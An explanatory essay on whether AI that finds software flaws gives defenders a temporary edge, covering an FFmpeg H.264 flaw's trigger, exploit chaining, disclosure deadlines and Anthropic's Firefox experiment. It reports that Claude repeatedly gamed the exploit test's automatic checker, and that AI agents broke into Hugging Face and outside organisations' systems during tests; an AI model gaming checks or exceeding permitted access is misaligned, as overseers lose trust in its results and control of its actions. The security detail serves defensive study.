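# The defender's window: whether AI that finds and fixes software flaws gives defenders a temporary advantage

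## How software flaws are found, exploited and fixed

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program or its configuration that an attacker could use to break a security rule, for example by reading another user's files or running code on someone else's computer. For decades people found flaws by reading code and running automated tests. In 2026 large language models, which are AI systems trained on text and computer code, began to find thousands of them. The same models can write fixes and, increasingly, attacks. The defender's window is a limited period in which such AI helps software's defenders more than it helps attackers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in March 2026 that defenders had this advantage but that it was unlikely to last.

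Whether AI gives defenders a temporary advantage depends on how flaws are found, exploited and fixed. To get a flaw fixed, someone has to find it, show that it is real, judge how serious it is and report it privately to the maintainers, the people or company responsible for the software. The maintainers then write and release a fix, and users install it. An attacker also has to find the flaw and show that it is real, but then has to turn the malfunction into control of a machine. A video decoder flaw that Anthropic made public in April 2026 went through most of these steps.

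### A mistake in a video decoder

FFmpeg is a free library for reading and writing video and audio, and a great many programs include it. The flaw was in its code for H.264, a widely used video format. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how the flaw worked.

H.264 divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into slices. When the decoder smooths the edges between blocks, it sometimes needs pixels from a neighboring block, but only if both blocks belong to the same slice. FFmpeg therefore keeps a table that records the slice number for each block position. Before decoding, it fills the table with 65,535, the largest number an entry can hold, to mark every position as not yet belonging to a slice. The slice numbers come from a separate counter, which had no upper limit and could go far past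 65,535.

Real video uses only a few slices per frame, so the counter stays far below 65,535. But an attacker can build a file in which one frame has 65,536 slices. The last slice then has the same number as the empty entries in the table, some of which lie just past the edge of the picture. When the decoder compares a block at the edge with the empty entry beside it, the numbers match, so it treats a nonexistent block as a real neighbour, writes a few bytes outside the memory it reserved, and crashes.

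The choice of marker dates from 2003, when FFmpeg gained its H.264 decoder. It became a security problem only in 2010, when a programmer reorganised the surrounding code, and nobody reported it for the next 16 years.

### Why testing missed it

No method can determine for every possible program whether it is free of flaws. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes this limit to Rice's theorem, a result in computer science. Testers therefore have to try a sample of a program's possible inputs. One of their main tools is fuzzing, in which they feed a program huge numbers of random or randomly altered inputs and watch for crashes.

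FFmpeg has been tested with deliberately altered files more than almost any other software. *FFmpeg and a thousand fixes* (Jurczyk and Coldwind, 2014) describes a campaign that the two engineers ran at Google for over two years. They took sample media files from public collections, altered them by simple rules and ran the results through FFmpeg on about 500 processor cores. Later they used 2,000 cores, more sophisticated alterations and extra samples that made the program run more of its code. Each round typically produced fewer crashes than the one before. By January 2014 the FFmpeg project had accepted 1,120 fixes, some of them for security flaws, but the engineers still advised against opening untrusted media files with FFmpeg.

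The slice flaw was in the code throughout that campaign and survived later ones. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tools had run the faulty line five million times. They probably missed the flaw because the line fails only at one slice number, and fuzzing, which tests inputs similar to its starting samples, would almost never turn ordinary video into a frame with 65,536 usable slices.

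A language model can read the code instead. Carlini and colleagues used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations. They placed FFmpeg and its source code in an isolated container and gave the model a short prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. In a typical run, the model read the code, identified possible flaws, ran the program to test for them, and reported either a flaw or that it had found none. To avoid collecting the same bug hundreds of times, the researchers pointed each run at a different file, starting with those the model had ranked as most likely to contain flaws, such as files that process raw data from the internet. Several hundred runs over FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found the slice flaw and a number of others. Anyone who notices both the unlimited counter and the reserved value in the code can work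 out the dangerous input without having to find it by chance.

### Proof of concept and triage

A proof of concept confirms a suspected flaw with an input that triggers it but doesn't give an attacker control. For the FFmpeg flaw, a video file that crashes the decoder is enough.

A computer can confirm memory errors like this one. Operating systems, browsers and media libraries are mostly written in C and C++, which do not stop a program from reading or writing outside the memory it has reserved. Testers can build the program with AddressSanitizer, a tool that adds a check to memory accesses and halts the program with a report when one goes out of bounds. The report shows that the error happened, even if the model that proposed it gave a wrong explanation. Carlini and colleagues had found no false positives in FFmpeg. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026), the maintainer of the program-analysis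 tool radare2, describes a batch of 372 reports from an Anthropic scanning service. The reports came with crash logs and steps to reproduce each error, and according to pancake none was a false positive.

Logic flaws are harder to confirm. The program breaks no low-level rule but does something its designers didn't intend, such as letting someone log in without a password. It doesn't crash, so a fuzzer has nothing to detect, and confirming the flaw requires knowing what the login page is for. Carlini and colleagues could not use their near-perfect test on the flaws of this kind that the model reported.

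Even a confirmed crash needs triage, which means checking whether the flaw is real, how severe it is and whether someone has already reported it. Anthropic first has another run of the model assess each report and filter out bugs that matter only in obscure situations. Outside security firms then reproduce many of the remaining findings and write them up for the maintainers. Anthropic says on its public dashboard of reported flaws that this human review is the step that limits the pace of the process.

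### From a crash to a working attack

An exploit is a working attack that uses one or more flaws to gain something, such as running the attacker's code. For memory errors, most of the work comes after the proof of concept. The attacker first needs partial control, such as the ability to write a chosen value to a chosen place or read memory that should stay hidden. The FFmpeg flaw puts only a few bytes in the wrong place. Its finders did not rate it as critical and thought it would be difficult to turn into a working exploit.

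An attacker with partial control must then get past mitigations, which are protections that limit what the attacker gains from a flaw. Operating systems place code and data at random addresses, so an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know where they are. They also prevent programs from running code stored in writable memory. Browsers run a web page's code in a sandbox, a process with very little access to the rest of the computer. CSET notes that such protections act while the program runs and are not visible in the faulty code, so an attacker, human or machine, usually has to experiment on a running system.

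Attackers get past mitigations by chaining flaws. Carlini and colleagues give an example from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. One flaw lets the attacker read a hidden address, which defeats the randomisation of the memory layout. A second flaw then lets the attacker overwrite the data that determines what a user may do. An attack that starts from a web page needs a further flaw to escape the sandbox. The exploit also has to work reliably and, ideally, leave the program running.

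Some flaws require little of this work. CSET observes that when a website passes a visitor's text to the operating system as a command, an exploit often takes only a few lines of code. A flaw that lets anyone log in as administrator requires almost no further work. Project Zero (2019), Google's team for finding unknown flaws in widely used software, reports in its disclosure FAQ that attackers who reuse published flaws prefer design and logic errors for this reason. The work needed to turn a flaw into an attack therefore depends on the kind of flaw, and evidence from memory errors in well-protected software shows close to the most that is needed.

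Defenders also write exploits, because trying an attack can show that a mitigation they were relying on does not apply or that a fix has failed.

### The private report and its deadline

A flaw that the maintainers don't yet know about is called a zero-day, because they have had no days to fix it. Defenders who find one usually report it privately and publish it only after a set time or once a fix exists, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Reporting privately keeps the details from attackers, and the time limit puts pressure on the maintainers. For over a decade, Google's researchers let software companies choose the publication date, but many fixes took more than six months and some flaws were never fixed. Google's Project Zero team so adopted a 90-day deadline, after which it publishes whether or not a fix is ready. By July 2025, only 95 of its 2,131 reports under that rule had become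 public without a patch.

If a patch arrives before the deadline, the finder has usually waited another 30 to 45 days before publishing technical details, so that users can install the patch first. Both the deadline and this wait are now getting shorter.

| Policy | From report to publication | Extra wait after a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days |
| Project Zero, since 13 November 2026 | 90 days | None |
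| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | 60 days | None |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | 30 days | None |
| Anthropic, reports made before 2027 | 90 days | 45 days |
| Anthropic, reports made from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | 30 days |

For flaws that attackers are already using, both organisations aim to publish after seven days.

They give the same main reason for the change, which is that a flaw one party finds with AI is now more likely to be found by others. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports a rising rate of such rediscovery but gives no figure. The FFmpeg flaw is limited evidence of this. Several teams found it again with their own tools, but only after Anthropic had described it. *FFmpeg H.264 decoder slice table sentinel collision* reports one such rediscovery, made from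 the compiled program alone with a smaller Claude model for less than $12. The researcher knew the flaw was there, and adjusted the tool after a first attempt failed to connect the pieces. The result shows that the flaw could be found again cheaply, but not that anyone else would have found it in time to matter.

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about the wait between a patch and the release of full details. Writing for Project Zero, Silvanovich (2026) argues in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers using language models can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so withholding the details creates a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic still withholds full details for 30 days so that users can install the fix before precise attack instructions become public.

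### Patch, release and installation

A good patch removes the cause of a flaw. CSET warns against the common mistake of blocking only the attack described in the bug report and leaving other routes to the same error open. The FFmpeg patch, by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, makes the decoder reject any slice number of 65,535 or more, so no video can produce the collision.

The patch reached FFmpeg's users in stages. The project maintains several versions at once, and remotebranch.eu's *Commit graph*, a copy of the project's log of code changes, has the patch among entries from mid-March 2026 for one version and among entries from early May for another. Any product that carries its own copy of FFmpeg must then adopt the corrected code and send out an update, and someone must install that update on each machine.

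Once a flaw is public, it is an N-day on every system that still lacks the fix. Carlini and colleagues consider N-days more dangerous than zero-days in some ways, because the attacker knows the flaw exists and can use the patch to find it. Exposure time, the period that matters to a machine's owner, runs from when an attacker could know of the flaw until the fix is installed on that machine. Silvanovich calls the last part, from the fix's release to its installation, the "patch gap".

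A model that can find a flaw may not be able to exploit it. Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind Anthropic's claim of March 2026, turned the flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. A model that is much better at finding flaws than exploiting them helps defenders more than attackers, provided the fixes are installed. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers have released a fix, which may be long before most of the affected machines have it.

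## The argument for a temporary advantage and its premises

Between March and August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both argued that AI gave defenders a temporary advantage. They used similar words for claims about different things: what a model can do, who can use it, and how soon attackers will use such models widely. Evidence against one of these claims may not weaken the others.

### Three claims about a window

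Anthropic made its version of the argument in March 2026, after searching for flaws in the Firefox browser. It described Claude Opus 4.6 as "currently far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them" and concluded that defenders had the advantage. It thought this capability gap was unlikely to last very long, and urged developers to use "this window" to make their software more secure. Attackers could also use Opus 4.6, so the defenders' advantage depended on the model being bad at exploiting flaws.

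A month later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Anthropic described this model as free of that weakness. It said AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at both finding and exploiting flaws, so defenders needed a head start, a period when they have a capable model and attackers have nothing comparable. It expected similar capabilities to spread before long, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely. Anthropic also hoped for more than a temporary lead, and called the programme a step towards "a durable advantage" for defenders.

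In *The Defender's Window*, published on 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, urged organisations to act within months. Shortly before, OpenAI's own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Earlier that year OpenAI had begun releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders. But other companies had since published open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Brockman thought these were only a few months behind the best models, so by his account the defenders' head start was nearly over. He still thought defenders could gain an advantage over attackers if they moved first. Companies could start on most of his ten recommendations at once, such as giving the security team an AI agent with approved access to the code, scanning internet-facing services first, and having the agent draft and test fixes while people review the consequential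 ones.

Ten days later OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations. The signatories warn of "a limited window" to strengthen defences before AI-enabled attacks become far more widespread "in the coming months". The window's value depends on how much defenders repair before then. The signatories do not claim that models are worse at attack than at defence, or that attackers lack capable models.

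Exposure time is the period in which attackers can use a flaw before the fix is installed. It differs from the defender's window, because defenders want exposure time to be short and the window to be long. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calls a similar period, between an attacker's exploit and the defender's response, the "vulnerability window". If a model finds a flaw while defenders have the advantage, but a machine's owner installs the fix only after attackers have caught up, the early discovery does little to protect that owner. It may even do harm, because attackers can use the published fix to find the flaw.

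### The premises

The argument of March 2026 has four premises:

1. AI models find and fix flaws better than they exploit them.
2. This difference helps defenders more than it helps attackers.
3. Defenders can turn findings into installed fixes in time.
4. The difference, or the defenders' exclusive access to capable models, will end.

If all four premises are true, defenders have a real but temporary advantage. The April and August claims need a different starting premise, because neither depends on models being bad at writing exploits.

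| Version | Where the advantage comes from | Premises it needs | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap (March) | Models exploit flaws badly | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Models that exploit flaws as well as they find them |
| Head start (April) | Attackers have no comparable model | 2, 3 and 4, with exclusive access in place of 1 | A comparable model in attackers' hands |
| Period to act (August) | Attackers do not yet use AI widely | 3 and 4, with slow uptake by attackers in place of 1 | Widespread AI-enabled attacks |

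The August version hardly depends on premise 2, since a tool that attackers rarely use already helps defenders more. Every version depends on defenders installing fixes in time. Without premise 4, the advantage would last, as Anthropic and Brockman both hope it eventually will.

### Whether the capability gap helps defenders more

If a model finds flaws for anyone who asks but writes good fixes and poor exploits, it shortens the defender's remaining work and does little to shorten the attacker's. This reasoning behind premise 2 is sound, but it compares only how much help each side gets, and a defender who gets more help can still finish later. To finish first, the defender has to install a fix in less time than the attacker takes to complete an exploit, or start earlier.

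An expert attacker could use AI to find a flaw, then write the exploit by hand. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, expected more attacks combining AI and human work in the short term, such as those in which AI writes exploits for single flaws and a person chains them together. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a 2017 study in which turning a flaw into an exploit took about three weeks on average. Guo and colleagues report that hospital systems take an average of 471 days to deploy a fix. If both sides learned of a flaw on the same day, the expert would have a working exploit more than a year before the average hospital deployed a fix, even without AI's help after the discovery.

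A browser is a much better case for defenders. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed most of the flaws that Anthropic reported in a single release and sent it to hundreds of millions of users. An expert who found one of the same flaws would have had far less time to use it.

Models' weakness at writing exploits limits how many people can attack. Murphy and Stone argue that a shortage of skilled attackers, rather than of vulnerable targets, has held down the number of attacks. A model that finds flaws but cannot exploit them leaves most of that shortage in place. The capability gap therefore protects defenders mainly from people who could not have written the exploit themselves, and much less from governments and skilled criminal groups.

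The difficulty of building exploits gives no protection when an attack doesn't need an elaborate one. Someone who finds a leaked password can log in with it. Brockman reports that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in used leaked credentials as well as previously unknown flaws, and the open letter lists excessive permissions, misconfigurations and weak authentication among the weaknesses that expose systems. For all of these, most of the attacker's work is finding the weakness, which models are good at.

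The repair is often quick too. Brockman asked ChatGPT, using a publicly available model, to check his personal website. In about 15 minutes it found 13 issues, including settings that let others forge email from his address and an insecure version of a common code library. Over the next hour it fixed them by operating the site's control panels, which an outsider could not have done. Brockman thought many of the issues probably weren't exploitable on their own. His site is also very easy to repair because it has one owner, its pages don't change in response to visitors, and no essential service depends on it. Still, the example shows that AI can help an owner who looks for flaws more than it helps an attacker, even when the flaws are trivial to exploit, because the owner has the authority to fix them.

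Some systems have no such owner. If a model finds a flaw in an abandoned program and nobody writes or installs a fix, defenders gain nothing from the discovery. Attackers gain at least a little, even from a model that is poor at exploits, so Premise 2 fails completely in this case.

Many firms are what Murphy and Stone call "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, have few security staff and install updates slowly. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks and 40% used two-factor authentication. Such firms have often escaped attack because skilled attackers had richer targets to spend their time on. AI lowers the cost of each attack, which makes these firms worth attacking too.

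Murphy and Stone use this to qualify an older theoretical result by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. In that result, extra investment in finding flaws tends to help the attacker when both sides invest little, because the attacker is likely to find something the defender missed, but it helps the defender when both invest a lot, because a system that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws and the defender can eventually find them all. The defender's advantage at high investment assumes that the defender keeps investing. Murphy and Stone argue that for a firm that doesn't, more capable AI brings more attacks with little to offset them.

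The capability gap helps defenders most in software like Firefox, where exploits are hard to write and a well-staffed maintainer can deliver fixes to most users quickly. Anthropic based its general conclusion about defenders on such a case.

### Whether exclusive access helps

During a head start, attackers lack the model, but they can still learn from the fixes and disclosures that defenders publish. Premise 2 then depends on whether exclusive access helps defenders more than these publications help attackers.

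Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, tested this in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) using public records of vulnerabilities. Mosk compared large US firms in Project Glasswing with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. After Glasswing launched, the firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms and took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%. Most of that fall came from flaws that attackers were already exploiting at the time of disclosure. Mosk considers these results consistent with defenders finding flaws before attackers do.

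The result is good news for defenders, but weaker than the fall of about two thirds in the exploited share suggests. Disclosures more than doubled while the number of exploited flaws did not change, so the share had to fall by more than half. The extra disclosures did not visibly help attackers, but attackers did not run short of flaws to use either. The comparison is also between access to Mythos Preview and the weaker AI tools that Chinese firms had, and the records do not show when users installed the fixes.

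### Standing advantages of attack and defence

Attackers and defenders had different strengths long before language models. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that favour defence and nine that favour attack from earlier literature, and considered how AI might strengthen or weaken each. The table lists them in Lohn's order, and arguments in the same row are not paired.

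| In favour of defenders | In favour of attackers |
|---|---|
| They design and configure the systems | One success can be enough |
| Backups and manual operation limit the damage | They choose the target |
| They can watch their own networks | They choose the moment |
| They can install as much computing power as they can afford | They choose what to steal or break |
| An intruder has to get past every layer of protection | Most targets are easy to find |
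| They outnumber attackers and can share what they learn | Defensive changes must not disrupt normal work |
| Attacks take time to prepare and carry out | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attacks risk retaliation | Many systems repeat the same weakness |
| Most attacks are illegal | Many systems depend on the same few components |

Defenders' control over their own systems is what AI might strengthen most. They decide which machines connect to the internet, who may log in and whether to offer a risky service at all. Large companies employ experts to make these decisions well, but most organisations cannot. Lohn suggests that if expert-level AI became widely available, a small organisation could configure its systems as well as a large one, and might become the harder target because it has less to attack.

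Defenders can also give a model complete access to private code. An intruder who tried to copy a gigabyte of software out of a company, or to analyse it on the company's own machines, would risk detection. Defenders do not have this advantage with open-source software, which an attacker can download and search without that risk. The programs in which Anthropic has demonstrated its models, FFmpeg, Firefox and the Linux kernel, are all open source.

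Lohn uses a thought experiment to explain why one success can be enough for an attacker. A strong defensive model finds and blocks a million possible ways in, and a weaker attacking model finds only a thousand. If even one of the thousand is missing from the defender's million, the attacker has a usable route. For example, if each of the attacker's routes independently has a 99.9% chance of already being blocked, the chance that all thousand are blocked is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the attacker gets in about 63% of the time.

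That calculation assumes the two models search roughly at random. Lohn also considers the opposite case, where the better model finds everything the weaker one finds and more. The attacker would then need an equally good model to find anything new, so a head start would be very valuable. When Anthropic shortened its disclosure deadlines, it reported a rise in rediscovery. This suggests that searches overlap, but without a figure it doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. Many attacks also require chaining several flaws, which makes the attacker's task harder than the calculation implies.

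The need for reliability slows defenders down. In 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed computers and grounded airlines, so administrators have good reason to test updates before installing them. An attacker whose tool fails can usually try again, although a failed attempt may reveal the method. Lohn observes that writing a patch has not historically been the main difficulty and that installing it often takes much longer. If so, AI could help defenders more by testing updates than by writing them. In March 2026 Anthropic credited models with finding and fixing flaws, but writing the fixes was already fairly quick.

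Lohn concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI favours attack or defence, and CSET's own edition of the study repeats this. Attackers and defenders have too many different goals, so Lohn does not combine the arguments into an overall verdict.

### Forecasts that attackers would gain first

Guo and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI would probably benefit attackers more in the short term. They examined each stage of an attack and of a defence to assess marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what attackers could already do. One of their reasons is that attackers can use the same skills as defenders. An intruder can use a tool that finds flaws for a maintainer, and a tool that traces the cause of a crash also helps someone exploit it. Another reason is that errors harm defenders more. A false alarm from a defensive system interrupts someone's work and a missed attack may be a disaster,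 whereas an attacker who targets thousands of machines can accept failure on most of them.

Some of their evidence is out of date. In the tests they reviewed, the best language models scored only about 30% on a benchmark for recognising vulnerable code, using a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. They also found that AI had little practical use in triage or repair. Models in 2026 find large numbers of flaws and propose working fixes. The arguments about the consequences of errors and the slow installation of fixes do not depend on those scores, and better models have not yet removed either problem.

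The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* makes a similar forecast, but the significant "window" of opportunity it describes is for attackers. They can exploit the delay while bureaucratic organisations adopt AI, though it expects defenders to have the long-term advantage. The security writer Daniel Miessler, in a passage Schneier quotes in *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance*, estimates that attackers will have the advantage for three to five years, and for much longer against less advanced teams. After that he expects defenders to win because their AI will know what each application does and which parts of the organisation matter.

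These forecasts reverse the order that Brockman proposes, in which defenders have their best opportunity now and attackers catch up later. The disagreement is mostly about who adopts AI first. Guo and colleagues had themselves recommended giving defenders early access to shift the balance, and Project Glasswing did so a year later. Brockman's order may well hold for firms inside such a programme, but the earlier forecasts still apply to an organisation with no special access and no staff to act on the findings.

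### The open letter and its critics

The signatories of the August letter ask every organisation to treat cyber defence as an immediate priority for its leaders, and ask security vendors to test their products against the best available models. They want governments to fund defence for essential services that lack money or staff, and AI companies to provide access to models, training and funding. Axios pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* that the signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and named no specific investments.

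Many of the firms issuing the warning could also profit from it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) reports that most of the vendors on the list already market AI security products, and that OpenAI has its own, called Daybreak. John Gallagher, a vice president at the security company Viakoo, told the outlet that a developer that releases more capable models while warning of imminent disaster is "kind of like an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". Some recent events support the comparison. *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, notes that besides the Hugging Face break-in, an Anthropic model had entered the systems of three outside organisations during a test, and Meta had disclosed something similar.

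A commercial motive is a reason to look for independent evidence, and there is some. Nine days before the letter, three US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens industrial controllers in sectors including water utilities. Gallagher himself accepts the letter's technical premise, as does Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security. She told SiliconANGLE that AI can cause serious problems without inventing new techniques, because it can find old weaknesses and combine known methods much faster. Both work for companies that sell security products, so neither is a disinterested judge of the threat.

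The signatories respond to the charge of arson mainly by arguing that capable models will spread regardless of what any one company does. They describe cyber capabilities as advancing worldwide, and Brockman points to open-weight models that are only months behind OpenAI's. This only partly answers the charge, because if other developers trail the leaders by a few months, the leaders still influence when attackers get a given capability.

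They can also point to some practical help. SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* lists three commitments OpenAI made alongside the letter. OpenAI will subsidise access to its Daybreak models for public bodies, non-profits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure. It will let companies have authorised partners test their defences and report weaknesses privately, and it will keep publishing security tools and findings. Anthropic had already committed up to $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Most of that sum is credit for Anthropic's own product, which helps maintainers find flaws but doesn't pay anyone to install the fixes.

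Gallagher's more serious objection is that operators of critical infrastructure never had the advantage the letter describes. "In OT and critical infrastructure, the current pace of remediation is glacial", he said. OT, or operational technology, means the computers that run physical machinery. Before updating them, an operator has to negotiate a time to stop work and coordinate the devices and applications involved, and a machine that fails to restart can cost a great deal of money. A model that finds flaws in this equipment faster mainly adds to the known flaws that nobody has fixed.

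The signatories partly concede this. They write that the teams protecting critical infrastructure have long lacked resources. Where an operator cannot patch a system without disrupting an essential service, they recommend "compensating controls", other protections that make the flaw harder to reach or limit the damage. Disconnecting a controller from the internet, for example, can be much quicker than replacing its software, though it still takes staff who know the plant. A water utility could use the coming months to isolate its equipment and practise running it by hand, but it would have no advantage over attackers while it prepared.

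## The Firefox experiment that showed a gap between finding and exploiting

Anthropic based the first premise, that AI models find and fix flaws better than they exploit them, on an early 2026 experiment with the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 searched Firefox for unknown flaws for two weeks, then tried to turn the flaws it found into working attacks (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*).

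### From old flaws to new ones

In late 2025 an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, had come close to solving every task in CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities. The researchers wanted a harder test, so they began by collecting past Firefox flaws and asking Claude to find them again in old versions of the code. Firefox is large and complex, and engineers have tested it heavily for decades.

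Opus 4.6 reproduced a high percentage of the old flaws, which surprised the team because each had taken people a lot of work to uncover. But some of the flaws may have been in the model's training data, so it may have remembered them rather than worked them out. The team therefore looked for unreported flaws in the current version of Firefox.

### Two weeks of searching

Claude started with Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs contained in web pages. Researchers can analyse the engine separately from the rest of the browser, and it processes code from any site a user visits. After 20 minutes Claude reported a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, which may let an attacker put other data there. One researcher confirmed the flaw on a separate virtual machine, and two colleagues checked it again before the team reported it to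 Mozilla with a patch Claude had written. By then Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the engine.

Mozilla asked the team to send everything in bulk, even crashes that might be unrelated to security. By the end, Claude had scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and the team had submitted 112 reports. All 112 described real bugs, according to Carlini and colleagues, but only 22 were vulnerabilities. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* reports that some of the other 90 were failed internal checks of a kind that fuzzing also finds, while others were types of logic error that Mozilla's fuzzers had missed.

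Mozilla (2026) listed the flaws fixed in Firefox 148 and rated 14 of the 22 that Claude found as high severity, seven as moderate and one as low. Thirteen were use-after-free errors, and most of the rest were other memory errors. The 14 high-severity flaws equalled almost a fifth of all the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in 2025. Anthropic also found that the 22 exceeded the number of Firefox vulnerabilities reported from all sources combined in any single month of 2025.

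Many reports written with AI had wasted maintainers' time, so they had good reason to distrust them. These reports came with minimal test cases, which Mozilla says let its engineers reproduce each error quickly and start on fixes within hours. The work still took a lot of people. Brian Grinstead, a senior engineer at Mozilla, told Axios for *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* that the organisation had mobilised as if for a security incident. Mozilla reported in its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) that its own security team then found dozens more vulnerabilities. Mozilla expects that other widely used software has a similar backlog of flaws that AI can now uncover.

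### The exploit test

For the second part, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 the flaws they had submitted to Mozilla and asked it to write exploits. According to *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the target was a stripped-down version of the JavaScript shell, a program that runs Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser. It stood in for the process that handles a web page's code, but without the sandbox that normally confines that process and without some of the browser's other protections.

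A script running in this shell should have no access to the computer's files. To succeed, an exploit had to read a secret file on another machine and write a copy of it to a set location. An automatic checker ran each exploit in a fresh copy of the shell and looked for the copied file. The researchers had to tighten the checker several times, because Claude kept finding ways to pass it that didn't count as exploits.

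They ran the test about 350 times on dozens of bugs, which cost about $4,000. To give the model its best chance, they varied the hints so that it looked at different code in different runs. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice, in about 0.6% of runs. Five other Claude models, including Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, never succeeded.

The exploit the team analysed used a flaw in WebAssembly, a format that lets browsers run compiled programs. For one kind of function call, Firefox took a shortcut that skipped checking whether the caller and the called function used the same type for the data passed between them. One could send a number that the other would treat as the location of an object in memory. Claude used this confusion to learn where objects were, then to read and write memory of its choosing, and finally to run its own code. The crashing input from the search had already achieved most of the first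 step.

### Why exploiting lagged

A crash or a report from AddressSanitizer gives a clear sign that a model has found a memory error. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, who used the same model to find more than 500 flaws in other open-source software, concentrated on memory errors for this reason. A model can test a suspected flaw and drop the idea at once if it was wrong. The exploit test also had an automatic checker, but only a finished exploit could pass it, so a run that completed most of the work counted the same as one that achieved nothing.

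A search is also easy to divide. Each copy of the model can take a different file and work independently, as in the FFmpeg search. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes the same arrangement in a search that Mozilla later ran itself. The search can still succeed if most copies find nothing. The Anthropic experiment produced 112 reports from nearly 6,000 files, or about one for every 54 files.

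Extra copies help less with an exploit, because each step needs the result of the one before. If an exploit took five steps and a model had a 50% chance of completing each, the model's chance of completing all five would be 0.5 to the power of 5, or about 3%. The table repeats the calculation for more reliable models. The numbers in this example and in the table are invented.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all five |
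|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |

This assumes one try at each step, whereas a real model can go back and try another way. Still, it shows how a model could be fairly good at every part of the work and almost never finish. That could change quickly, because raising the model's chance at each step from 50% to 80% would raise its chance of finishing about tenfold.

The WebAssembly exploit is consistent with this explanation. Ben Asher and colleagues suspect that the flaw was easier to exploit than others because it needed no elaborate arrangement of memory and no second flaw to get past other protections. They don't know for certain why Claude succeeded here and failed with the rest.

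### How much the experiment supports

Opus 4.6 was clearly more useful for finding flaws in Firefox than for attacking it, but it is difficult to say how much more. It succeeded in two of 350 exploit runs and found 22 vulnerabilities, but nobody knows how many others it missed, so its success rate at finding them is unknown. Results per attempt aren't a fair comparison either, because many files probably had no flaw to find and every exploit run started from known bugs. The model found one vulnerability for about every 270 files and produced one exploit for every 175 runs, which doesn't mean that exploiting was easier.

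Some of those bugs may have been impossible to exploit. Mozilla's severity guide puts most memory corruption in the "high" category, and Mozilla generally rates bugs by their crash symptoms without building an exploit to check. No human expert attempted the same task for comparison. A month later, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a rerun of the test, which is the best evidence that the earlier model's limitations were the main obstacle.

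Ben Asher and colleagues also say that finding the flaws was "an order of magnitude cheaper" than exploiting them. They give the cost of the exploit test, which was $2,000 per success, but not the cost of the search. They compare the cost of a bug report with that of a working attack, leaving out the work Mozilla's engineers did to check and fix the flaws. An attacker may need only one exploit, and can pay for hundreds of failed runs to get it. Cheap discovery helps defenders, but this figure doesn't show that they can protect a browser for less than it costs to attack one.

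Because the test left out Firefox's sandbox, it understated how hard a real attack would have been. The sandbox would have contained both exploits, and Grinstead told Axios that a single vulnerability, even a serious one, "is not enough to hack Firefox". None of the 22 vulnerabilities Claude found was listed as a sandbox escape, although other researchers had reported five that Mozilla fixed in the same release. Claude's lack of sandbox escapes is partly due to where Anthropic's team had it look. When Mozilla later used Opus 4.6 to look specifically for sandbox escapes, it found many previously unknown flaws that involved several of the browser's processes at once.

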